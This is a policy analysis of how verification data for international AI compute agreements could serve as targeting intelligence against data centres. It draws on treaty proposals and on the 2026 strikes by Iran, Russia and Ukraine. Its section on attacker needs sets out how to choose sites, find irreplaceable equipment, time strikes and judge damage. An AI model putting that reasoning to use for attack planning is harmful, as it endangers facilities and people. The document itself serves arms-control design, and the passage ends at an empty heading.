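# Can data that verifies AI compute agreements help an adversary attack the sites?

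## What an AI compute agreement would check, and what an attacker needs to know

An AI compute agreement is a proposed kind of arms-control treaty in which states would limit the computing power ("compute") behind advanced AI, or at least let one another monitor it. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of this compute. Rival governments would not take each other's word, so they would need evidence about where each country's data centres are, what hardware they hold and what that hardware is running. A military planner would like to have much the same facts about an enemy, so evidence of compliance can become targeting intelligence, meaning information that helps an attacker choose a site, find its weak points, time an attack or judge the damage.

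*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, names two dangers that could push even rivals to cooperate: AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and the loss of human control over AI systems. It also explains that promises would not be enough, because a state that held back while its rival secretly pressed on could end up weaker and hardly any safer.

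### Why the checks fall on chips

Chips are easier to count than trained models, which people can copy as files, or research ideas, which fit in a notebook. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of AI that outperforms people at everything. They call verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and because frontier development takes thousands of them. Few companies can make such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines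 that print their finest circuits.

The chips also need power and cooling, and cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres of at least about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), and a treaty would set its threshold in the same unit. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so a thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ in about 29 days. A run of 10²⁶ would take 100,000 of them the same time. At a kilowatt per chip, the smaller run needs about 1 megawatt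 and could fit in a building that would go unnoticed in satellite images, while the larger one needs about 100 megawatts. A rival would therefore learn much more from a list of sites under a low threshold, which would add many buildings that are hard to spot, than under a high one, which would mostly confirm buildings already in plain view.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect a cheating state to spread a forbidden run over many modest sites, so they conclude that the size threshold for monitoring may have to be low enough to include even fairly small data centres. They would also rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

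### No such agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no agreement of this kind is in force, and the great powers are not visibly close to one. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His account includes no compute limits, declarations or inspections. Neither government has explained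 how the promise on military decisions will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In September, Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026) reported that Washington planned to press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Some pressure in the other direction comes from the industry. According to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI wants limits on how powerful such systems become, and Anthropic wants slower development at the frontier. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests that Britain might still secure global guardrails through its own G20 presidency, provided the United States and China agree.

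No compute agreement has yet provided direct evidence of whether its data helps an attacker. The available evidence consists of analogies with older inspection regimes, theory, prototypes, and attacks on data centres outside any agreement, including the strikes of 2026. The prototypes are at an early stage, and Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or stress-tested. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most recent joint study, still calls for more research and testing to establish which arrangements both countries would accept.

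### A reference case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Neither country may carry out a training run above a set amount of computation unless it declares the run in advance and the run is monitored. Both countries can keep developing AI, and each gets warning of what the other is doing, which reduces the risk of a nasty surprise.

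In this reference case, the inspected state shows its compliance, and the monitoring state, or a body acting for it, checks that compliance. The duty is reciprocal, so each country has both roles. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, acknowledges that such an agreement would be hard to reach. If a small lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have no reason to give warning of anything. Other countries that host relevant chips would also have to cooperate. And training compute is only a proxy for capability, since newer reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computing when they are used, with no new training run to declare.

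The evidence starts with a declaration, a state's formal statement to the other party about its sites, chips or activities. Here it would consist of an inventory of the covered chips and a notice before each large run. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of big clusters would supply the information under national law, presumably through their own government, to a technical secretariat that both countries govern. The secretariat's staff would see the inventory, but whether the rival's intelligence service also sees it depends on the secretariat's rules and how well it keeps secrets. The intelligence service would more likely see it under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which supports independent checking by Washington and Beijing and gives intelligence agencies a part in finding the chips.

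Someone then has to check the list against the actual chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect the removal of declared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as possible today, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, a system of declarations, measurements and inspections for civilian nuclear material. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers export enforcement but discusses treaties as a later use, classes on-site inspection as established and invasive, and remote video inspection as somewhat invasive during set-up only.

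At this step the inspectors see the room as well as the chips. Collateral information is anything a check reveals beyond whether the state kept the rule. One way to limit it is managed access, where inspection rules let the host cover or withhold sensitive things while still showing whether the state complied. Daley's secretariat would ask for managed access when its other evidence suggested a breach. Each government would also keep using its national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, to monitor others without their help. Inspection rules do not restrict these methods, and analysts can compare what they collect with the declared data.

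To check what chips are doing, and not just how many there are, the monitoring state needs workload attestation, which is signed, tamper-evident evidence of what computation a set of chips performed. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources for it. Security features inside the chip can log its activity, network taps can record or fingerprint the data passing between machines, and sensors can measure things like power use, which varies with a chip's work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a cruder and less intrusive approach, with the equipment placed at the link between the whole data centre and the outside world. Power use, like timing, heat, sound and radio emission, can unintentionally leak information about what a chip is doing. Security engineers call such a leak a side channel, and a spy can read one as well as an inspector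 can.

Scher and Thiergart explain how a monitoring state could use such records to judge compliance, a method they call compute accounting. The state calculates how much work the chips could have done, subtracts the work it has confirmed, and checks whether the remainder is big enough to hide a forbidden run. At the rate above, 10,000 H100s can do about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If the threshold is 10²⁴, the records must account for about nine-tenths of what the site did, including commercial work, and perhaps military work, that the treaty does not restrict.

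Proposals differ most over who would read these records. The simplest arrangement gives inspectors the logs. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes one that reveals less. The inspected state's computers produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that each identify a piece of data without revealing it. Later the state brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. There, software that both sides have read checks the data against the codes and releases only the result. Zero-knowledge proofs and information barriers have a similar purpose. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement true while revealing nothing else, and an information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Harack thinks commercial technology of this type is good enough for ordinary business models but would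 not count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

In the last step, the secretariat compares the records with the chip inventory and reports its doubts, and the two governments decide whether there has been a breach and what to do about it. Political leaders and their intelligence advisers see the conclusions at this point, and in a dispute they will want to see more. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would have helped to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, but they would also have given spies an opportunity. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. This illustrates the transparency–security tradeoff, in which access that proves compliance can also give the monitoring state a military advantage.

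### What an attacker needs to know

According to Daley, a monitor checking a single training run could learn, for example, how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities support national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Facts like these bear on five questions for someone planning an attack.

- Which site matters? Large countries have many data centres, and an attacker wants the few that train leading models or serve the armed forces. Advance notice of a large run, if it names the site, is close to a direct answer.
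- Where is it? A big data centre cannot move and is hard to disguise. For a small one, the declared address may be news.
- What inside it is hard to replace? The damage lasts as long as the slowest repair. Chips are an obvious candidate, and probably a more serious one for China. Bessent said, as AsiaOne reports, that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence and that its own chips were probably many years behind.
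- When would an attack hurt most? The loss of a cluster near the end of a long run costs more than its loss on the first day, unless the laboratory keeps copies of the half-trained model somewhere else. The notice gives a start date, and regular records would give the progress.
- Did it work? A photograph can show a damaged roof without settling whether the machines still run. Reports of chip use that stop, shrink or start again would come much nearer to settling it.

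The information an attacker needs depends on the kind of attack. To plan an air or missile strike, an attacker needs to know where the site is, how important it is and have some idea of when to strike, but doesn't need to know what software the chips run. Physical sabotage, whether by an insider, a visitor or tampered equipment, depends on access and knowledge of the interior. Inspection visits and the devices inspectors install therefore matter more to a saboteur than the list of addresses.

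A cyberattacker can work from another continent, so a site's street address is of little use to them. They want to know which systems are in place and how those systems connect, and a monitoring device on the network might itself offer a way in. A thief is usually after the model, its code or its training data, and needs the data centre to stay intact. The best time for theft is after training is complete, whereas a strike meant to stop a model has to come earlier.

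Much of the technical work on verification focuses on preventing theft. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access and above all from theft. A system could fully meet that standard, and prove that a run followed the rules without exposing any part of the model, while the rival still knew the site's address, its size and the date the run began.

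## What attackers learn about data centres without any agreement

A rival may well have known a data centre's address and size before anyone declared them. Verification data helps an attacker only by adding to the intelligence the attacker already has, so any estimate of the harm has to start from that baseline. In an invented example, a planner is 95% sure which building holds a large training cluster, and a declaration confirms it, so the gain is 5 percentage points. The same declaration lists a small cluster that the planner had a 5% chance of finding, a gain of 95 points.

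A declaration can help an attacker even if it contains no new facts. A planner with forty missiles and sixty candidate buildings would benefit from an official list that ruled out twenty of them. But public sources are only part of the baseline. The United States and China also have spy satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and outsiders cannot tell how much those contribute. Measuring the baseline by public sources alone will therefore probably overstate what a declaration gives away.

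### The attacks of 2026

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026. No compute agreement covered the sites, so none of the three had declarations or inspection reports to work from. (Iran's nuclear facilities, which international inspectors had visited for years before Israel and the United States bombed them, are a different case.)

Iran struck first, on 1 March, when its drones hit three sites of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), AWS confirmed structural damage, power loss and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a second strike on Bahrain in April.

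AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, it announced that customer data in one Emirati zone and every Bahraini zone was permanently lost. Recovery in two other Emirati zones was still incomplete, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or copied data.

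Iran has explained its choice of targets only in general terms. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards picked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In July an Iranian army spokesman boasted of destroying a "huge data centre" in the Emirates. Vetogate's *إيران* (2026), an Egyptian news report, quotes him as saying that the United States, European countries and Israel had supported and invested in the centre over twenty years, as part of a plan to control the region. Neither statement explains how Iran knew what ran inside the buildings, or whether it knew. An attacker who knew only that an American company owned the site could have made the same claims by assuming the rest.

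In late November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US-linked data centres in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). He also told CNN that Iran had identified a list of American economic targets in the region (TechSpot, *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad*, 2026). Iran drew up the list Rezaei described without anyone's declarations.

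Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres in September. A drone attack on Kyiv on the 23rd caused internet problems for about 100,000 households, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*. One provider restored service to most customers in about two hours, while another temporarily lost nearly half its network. According to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026), Russia damaged a data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup on the 25th, but Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites. On the 26th Russia hit a data centre belonging to Cosmonova, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air.

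The attacks continued into October. On 6 October the operator Omega Telecom announced that its Kyiv data centre had stopped operating (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Kyiv Omega Telecom data center shut by Russian strikes*, 2026). On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data centre so completely that the company ruled out restoring it (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

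Russia's defence ministry said the centres processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was more broadly seeking other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks at the front. Russia would have needed to know what particular machines were doing to choose targets for the ministry's stated reason, but little more than a directory of telecoms companies to choose them for the broader one. The Datagroup and Cosmonova sites hit in September were in Kyiv office buildings that look like any others from above. But a company that rents out server space has to let customers know it exists, and its neighbours and former employees know the address.

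### Yandex

In October, Ukraine struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in what Kyiv called retaliation. Ukraine had not made data centres part of its air campaign before, according to Benson (2026), *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*. Drones hit the sites in Sasovo on 8 October, in Kaluga on the 9th and near Vladimir on the 11th. Sasovo and Vladimir went completely offline, and Kaluga lost part of its infrastructure. Ukraine then struck a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, on the 14th and one serving the social network VKontakte on the 18th, according to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

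Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike (Vedomosti, *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов*, 2026). Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that 2.84% of the data in Yandex's cloud was unrecoverable, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. It also cites expert estimates that replacing the equipment will take about six months. In mid-November, Udinmwen's *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* (2026) reported that Russian cloud servers were running at 90% of capacity.

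How Ukraine chose the sites is only partly known. The Sasovo data centre occupies former premises of a machine-tool plant that also serves defence firms. Ukraine did not comment officially on that strike, and Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) could not establish whether the plant or the data centre was the intended target. Given the strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir, it seems unlikely that the plant was the only target.

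Whatever sources Ukrainian intelligence used, it could have learned much about which sites mattered from public statements, most of them made for publicity. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training neural networks, according to Meduza, which cites an announcement on Yandex's own website. In September, a few weeks before the strike, employees had publicly shown off the equipment and named the town. Yandex had previously called Kaluga its most powerful data centre in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Russian state media had reported in 2024 that the Sberbank site would host the country's biggest supercomputer, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report.

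Yandex tried to hide four of its data centres by blurring them on its own online maps, and a search for their addresses did not bring up the company's name. The Russian outlet Verstka identified all four anyway, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media's article *Yandex Hides All Four Cloud Data Centers on Maps*. Nobody outside the company seems to know when the blurring began, so it may have come too late to hide the sites.

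The attacker could also learn a good deal about the results of the strikes. Yandex announced which sites had stopped. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks measured the company's connectivity at about 70% of normal after the first strike. Millions of Russians found they couldn't order a taxi. But these signs concerned ordinary services. Nearly a week after the first strike, neither Yandex nor Sberbank had disclosed whether any supercomputers were damaged, according to KSL's report. Yandex later moved all three of its machines elsewhere, which suggests that at least some of the hardware was worth moving.

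The strikes are good evidence that a state at war can find large commercial data centres and disable them for months without information from any treaty. They are weaker evidence about attacks on AI development, because most of the targets were cloud or telecoms sites. An attacker who wants to disrupt payments and television can do some harm by hitting almost any busy data centre, but stopping a particular training run requires hitting the right building at the right time.

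### What anyone can look up

Builders of large AI sites disclose much of the basic information about them because they need investors, customers and political support. The Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates, a planned campus of ten square miles, was already famous when Iran threatened it by name.

Construction produces a second set of records. According to Brookings, a large American site needs permits, environmental reviews and a high-capacity grid connection, which can take years to secure, before it can open. Much of this paperwork is public, and it often includes the site's planned power supply. Local opposition adds public hearings and newspaper coverage. Cook's article on the Iranian threat includes an aerial photograph of a half-built data centre in California, with a caption that gives its capacity as 49.5 megawatts. Some American developers now build their own power plants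 beside their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection. This may mean fewer grid filings, but satellite images can show the power plant as well as the data centre.

Commercial satellite images let outsiders check these claims and follow construction. UNITED24 Media puts the Sasovo site's capacity at up to 12 megawatts, just above the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre, and the site shared an industrial estate with a factory. An analyst using only the images might have missed the home of Yandex's most powerful supercomputer, but the company's announcements made the images unnecessary for finding it.

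The research group Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements to estimate the power and computing capacity of the largest AI sites. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first among operating sites as of September, with an estimated 946 megawatts for the computers themselves, excluding cooling. Three digits suggest more precision than an outside estimate can have, and the uncertainty grows when the power figure is used to estimate the number of chips and then their total computing capacity. 946 megawatts would supply 946,000 chips at one kilowatt each, or 473,000 at two kilowatts each. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident about the power and still be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of two, and total computing capacity also depends on the chip model.

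For most purposes an attacker would not care whether the site has half a million chips or a million, because either number plainly makes it one of the most important in the world. A treaty inspector needs much better figures, because they have to account for nearly every chip. A declaration would add those figures, among other things, to what attackers can already learn without an agreement.

### What the public record leaves out

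Outsiders rarely know which work runs in which building. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin notes that two of the Yandex sites handled both everyday cloud services and AI, which can't be told apart by looking at the roof. Researchers can identify some of a company's customers from public internet data. The Digital Economic Security Lab at Aalto University and Oxford did this by checking which organisations use Yandex for email or for DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. Its *Data centre warfare* (2026) estimates that only about 5% of Russian public-sector domains depend directly on Yandex. This method identifies organisations that rely on the company, but it can't show which hall holds their data, and it misses customers whose use leaves no public trace, which is usually the case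 for training runs.

Attackers also have limited information about a site's internal layout. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power supplies, which an analyst can use to estimate the site's total number of chips. They do not show how many chips are in each hall, how they are connected or which rooms house the most sensitive work. Construction plans may reveal some of this, but the operator can change a hall's contents many times after the plans are filed.

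Spare capacity is harder still to judge from outside, and it determines how much an attack achieves. Yandex regularly rehearsed the loss of a data centre by shutting one down and moving its work to the others. The public learned how much spare capacity Yandex had only when the third strike used it up and Yandex Cloud switched to emergency mode. An attacker who had known the figure in advance would have known how many sites to hit. The timing of training runs is also hard to judge, because companies announce finished models but seldom say when a run started or how far along it is.

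Other clusters do not appear in the record at all, some because they are too small to stand out in satellite images. The owner of a military cluster has no customers or shareholders to publicise it to, and may be able to classify the paperwork. Even for a well-known commercial company, the number of sites can be uncertain. Press reports in October put the number of Yandex's large data centres at either five or six, though they may have used different definitions.

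### Do large sites have any location secret left to lose?

The locations of large commercial data centres in the United States are close to common knowledge. A Chinese analyst could compile a good list from company statements, local permits and purchased images, without using spies. Confirmation from the US government would add little to the addresses on that list, though it might correct some of the sizes. The risk from declaring addresses may be greater for other sites.

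China is less open, but its largest sites are not secret either. Its 2022 "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan names the regions where the government wants data centres. One is Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of the country's largest AI sites. Epoch AI examined it from outside in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) and estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. So American analysts can find such a site and make a reasonable guess at its size.

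Outside analysts have less evidence about what is inside Chinese data centres than American ones. US export controls give a Chinese company good reason to keep quiet about any restricted Nvidia chips it has obtained, and a foreign researcher cannot count on finding the kind of local filings that an American project generates. A reciprocal declaration would therefore reveal more about China than about the United States, even if both countries filled in identical forms. The United States would be confirming published facts about much of its commercial industry, while China would be supplying chip types and quantities that American analysts currently infer, along with the addresses of mid-sized sites they may have missed. The difference largely disappears for military and intelligence clusters, which both governments keep secret.

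The claim can also go out of date. The addresses of Yandex's supercomputers were well publicised until October. If the company keeps the new location secret, a register of chips would immediately reveal it. Other owners are trying to hide their data centres by changing the buildings. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that Russia's digital ministry has advised operators to make existing data centres less visible from the air and to put new strategic ones underground or in bunkers. The advice also sorts data centres by the damage that their loss would do. The top category covers those whose failure would disrupt the work of government for an hour or more, so a completed list of the sites in that category would be more useful to Ukraine than satellite pictures.

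Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the Emirati government is replacing the single Stargate campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. The campus was to cover ten square miles, so Iran would have learned nothing from a declaration of its address, but it could learn a great deal from the declared addresses of the new sites if the Emirates can keep them out of the press.

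## What declarations, inspections and workload records reveal

### Site and chip declarations

The Emirates plan to spread their AI chips over a network of hardened sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead have its members gather their chips into fewer places and tell an international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, where those places are.

The rules would apply to any set of AI chips, in one place or networked together, with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their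 serial numbers where available, and how the chips connect. States would update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any chips, except in an emergency, when they could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable.

A register lets the monitoring state check whether the chips on site match the list, and work out how much computing they could do in total. It can't prove that the inspected state has no other chips, but inspectors can compare it with sales records and satellite images. Serial numbers help inspectors trace a chip from the factory to the rack, or notice that a state has presented the same chip at two sites, but they are no use to someone planning a missile strike, who wants the addresses, as well as the chip counts and connections that indicate which sites could train a leading model.

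An address stays useful to an attacker for as long as the building is in use, and the updates would keep the rest of the list current. A state that moved its chips after an attack, as Yandex did, could do so quickly under the emergency rule, but it would soon have to report the new address.

The report would also reach the rival quickly. The draft requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. No other member has an equivalent right, so France or India would in effect give its register to two foreign governments without being entitled to see theirs.

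The draft covers leaks in less detail. It requires the Technical Body to protect commercial and state secrets, and inspectors who visit suspected sites to pass on only what is relevant. But it sets no penalty for leaking site data, and the only unauthorised disclosure it expressly makes a violation is revealing a whistleblower's identity. Scher and colleagues point out that staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency face criminal penalties for leaks, and negotiators could add similar penalties here. The main problem would remain, because the rival's armed forces could get the register legally from their own government. A complaint that one of the two powers had misused the register would go to an Executive Council that starts with only those two members and acts by consensus, so the accused government could presumably block any finding against itself.

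Scher and colleagues also outline a more gradual route to the full treaty. At an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities of data centres. The reports would leave out the models and algorithms to protect against theft, but an attacker choosing targets would still learn from the first report which sites matter and where they are.

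### Do fewer sites make better targets?

Scher and colleagues want to gather the chips together partly because that makes them vulnerable. They write in their commentary that consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and they expect the threat of a strike to discourage cheating. Another article of their draft treaty allows members to use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against anyone they have credible evidence is trying to build superintelligence. The register is therefore partly meant to help members target sites. The draft forbids using such attacks as a pretext for wider military aims, but an attacker who ignored that rule could use the same addresses.

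Consolidation would generally let data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, in private hands, and intelligence agencies probably know about them already. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of monitored facilities. A rival would struggle to find these smaller clusters otherwise. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether searchers could reliably locate a cluster of 1,000 chips, and think it may be quite difficult below 100.

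Suppose a state has 100 clusters of 500 chips each. To destroy all 50,000 chips, an attacker would have to find and hit 100 buildings. If the state moves the chips into five declared sites, the attacker has only five targets and knows where they are. Five sites are also easier to defend, since a government might be able to afford air defences for five places but not for a hundred. But the attacker probably still gains more than the defender, because the chips are no longer dispersed or hidden.

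Harack and colleagues describe a case in which exposing some sites could make war less likely. Two rivals agree to develop models only in large data centres at well-known locations, and to run finished models on smaller hardware that can stay hidden. If one starts to leave the agreement, the other can threaten its development sites but can't destroy the AI that its armed forces depend on. This reduces the temptation to strike first, because the victim would keep much of its ability to fight back.

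The argument assumes both states think that only developing AI, not using it, can shift the balance of power between them. That assumption looks weaker given reasoning models, which can improve without a new training run. The arrangement would also do little to deter an attacker who only wanted to delay the rival's next model.

### Chips that armed forces will not want to declare

Location data is very useful for verification because an inspector can go to the declared address and check whether every chip is there. But Harack and colleagues argue that if armed forces come to see AI chips as a crucial part of their power, they will not want a rival to be able to locate them all. Even in peacetime, the locations could help someone plan a cyberattack. Businesses would probably mind disclosure much less. The view about armed forces is a judgement that no negotiation has tested, but it fits how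 they treat other valuable equipment they can hide.

Harack and colleagues add that a check involves no tradeoff if it reveals only what the rival has already learned through its own intelligence. The objection therefore applies much more to classified clusters than to well-known sites such as Colossus 2.

The low threshold in the draft treaty makes the problem worse, because a military headquarters with three eight-chip servers would have to put them in a declared facility. The draft suggests that inspectors might need to be able to get from an international airport to any such facility within 12 hours. It offers sensitive sites lighter monitoring, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors, but they would still have to be on the register. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and worry that different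 rules for different sites could look unfair.

Leaving military chips out of the register would protect them but give a state an obvious place to cheat. At the rate used earlier, an exempt cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Harack and colleagues hope this can be solved with hardware that a rival can check without knowing where it is, though they call the idea speculative.

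### Floor plans and site visits

An inspector who has only an address can't tell whether they have seen the whole building. Design information, which covers the building's layout, power and cooling systems, and hardware arrangement, helps inspectors find out whether the site has a room, entrance or cable they don't know about. START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, is a precedent for sharing such information. Scher and colleagues note that it included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams.

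The list of what the register must contain does not mention floor plans, but without them inspectors would find it hard to place cameras and sensors. Harack and colleagues suggest checking that the building matches its design specifications, that the hardware and its connections are as declared, and that nothing passes unnoticed through the doors and other choke points.

Floor plans would also show an attacker the interior, which satellite images don't, including equipment that the whole site depends on and that may be hard to replace. The racks may change within months, but the building and its main power and cooling systems usually stay the same for years. If a government left the treaty and sent the inspectors home, its rival would still have the plans.

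On visits, inspectors confirm that the declared hardware exists and that nobody has altered it. Under the draft treaty, no training run above 10²² operations could start until both American and Chinese inspectors were at the site and had approved it in writing. The treaty would also provide for continuous monitoring at declared sites and up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year. Harack and colleagues expect less frequent visits, because nobody could inspect all of the world's millions of AI chips in detail at short intervals. They would send inspectors when a site first joins the system, after some repairs, at random, and when the monitoring state suspects something specific.

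One assessment is that inspectors using only their senses in a data centre would be very unlikely to pick up highly sensitive information. They would see only what they had come to examine, such as the building's layout, the hardware and its connections. This is reassuring about theft, since nobody can read a model by looking at a server. But a saboteur would want to know about the layout, the hardware and its connections, so it is not reassuring about physical attack.

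Harack and colleagues are encouraged by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors worked at sites more sensitive than data centres, after long negotiations over the rules. But according to Scher and colleagues, inspectors keeping continuous watch at former missile factories could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the site.

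Visitors may also notice guard routines, staff numbers and whatever else shares the site, which is why Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep military hardware away from AI data centres. Routines can change in weeks, so frequent visits give a rival much more current information than a single tour. On the other hand, a government may hesitate to bomb a building with its own inspectors in it, at least until it has called them home. (The devices that inspectors leave behind raise separate problems.)

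### Power and utilisation readings

Power readings and utilisation figures, which give the share of chips in use, indicate how hard a site is working. Countrywide electricity data can reveal an undeclared data centre. At a declared site, electricity data limits how much work the operator can hide, because the power drawn caps the number of chips that could have been running at full power.

The proposals disagree about how sensitive electricity data is. Scher and colleagues think it is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier to share. Harack and colleagues warn that the grid is strategically valuable, and that a badly designed exchange could reveal the locations of all major power users. Both are probably right, but about different kinds of data. A monthly total for one declared site reveals little that a rival couldn't estimate, but a national map of heavy users would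 also expose factories and military bases that have nothing to do with AI.

Harack and colleagues note that power readings taken from a single chip a thousand times a second can leak the data it is processing, even when the chip's privacy features are on. They think aggregated readings can't leak data this way, although they can still give an accurate estimate of how much computing took place.

Power readings help an attacker time a strike and, if the feed is live, judge the damage. The inspected state would presumably cut the feed in a war, so this advantage might last only for the first strike. A single reading loses most of its value within hours.

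### Network records

Chips that are training a large model together exchange data constantly. Scher and colleagues say that training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections than running a finished model. Network records can therefore help distinguish the two and also show whether several small sites are working on one large run.

Harack and colleagues propose equipment that would keep a full record of the traffic for the inspected state and send the monitoring state only cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify data without revealing it. The volume of traffic would make it impractical to record every exchange between chips, so they would put the equipment at the boundaries of groups of chips or of the whole data centre. They also warn that seeing everything that crosses a boundary doesn't guarantee understanding it, because a cheating operator could hide information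 in what looks like noise.

Encryption hides what machines send, but not how much they send or when, so the pattern of traffic can reveal which sites depend on one another. This could help an attacker find a site that matters more than its size suggests, or help a cyberattacker work out which systems connect. If the equipment produced a code for each exchange, the number of codes per hour would also reveal how busy the network was. Traffic figures go out of date in hours or days, but the map of connections stays accurate until the operator rebuilds the network.

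### Workload attestations

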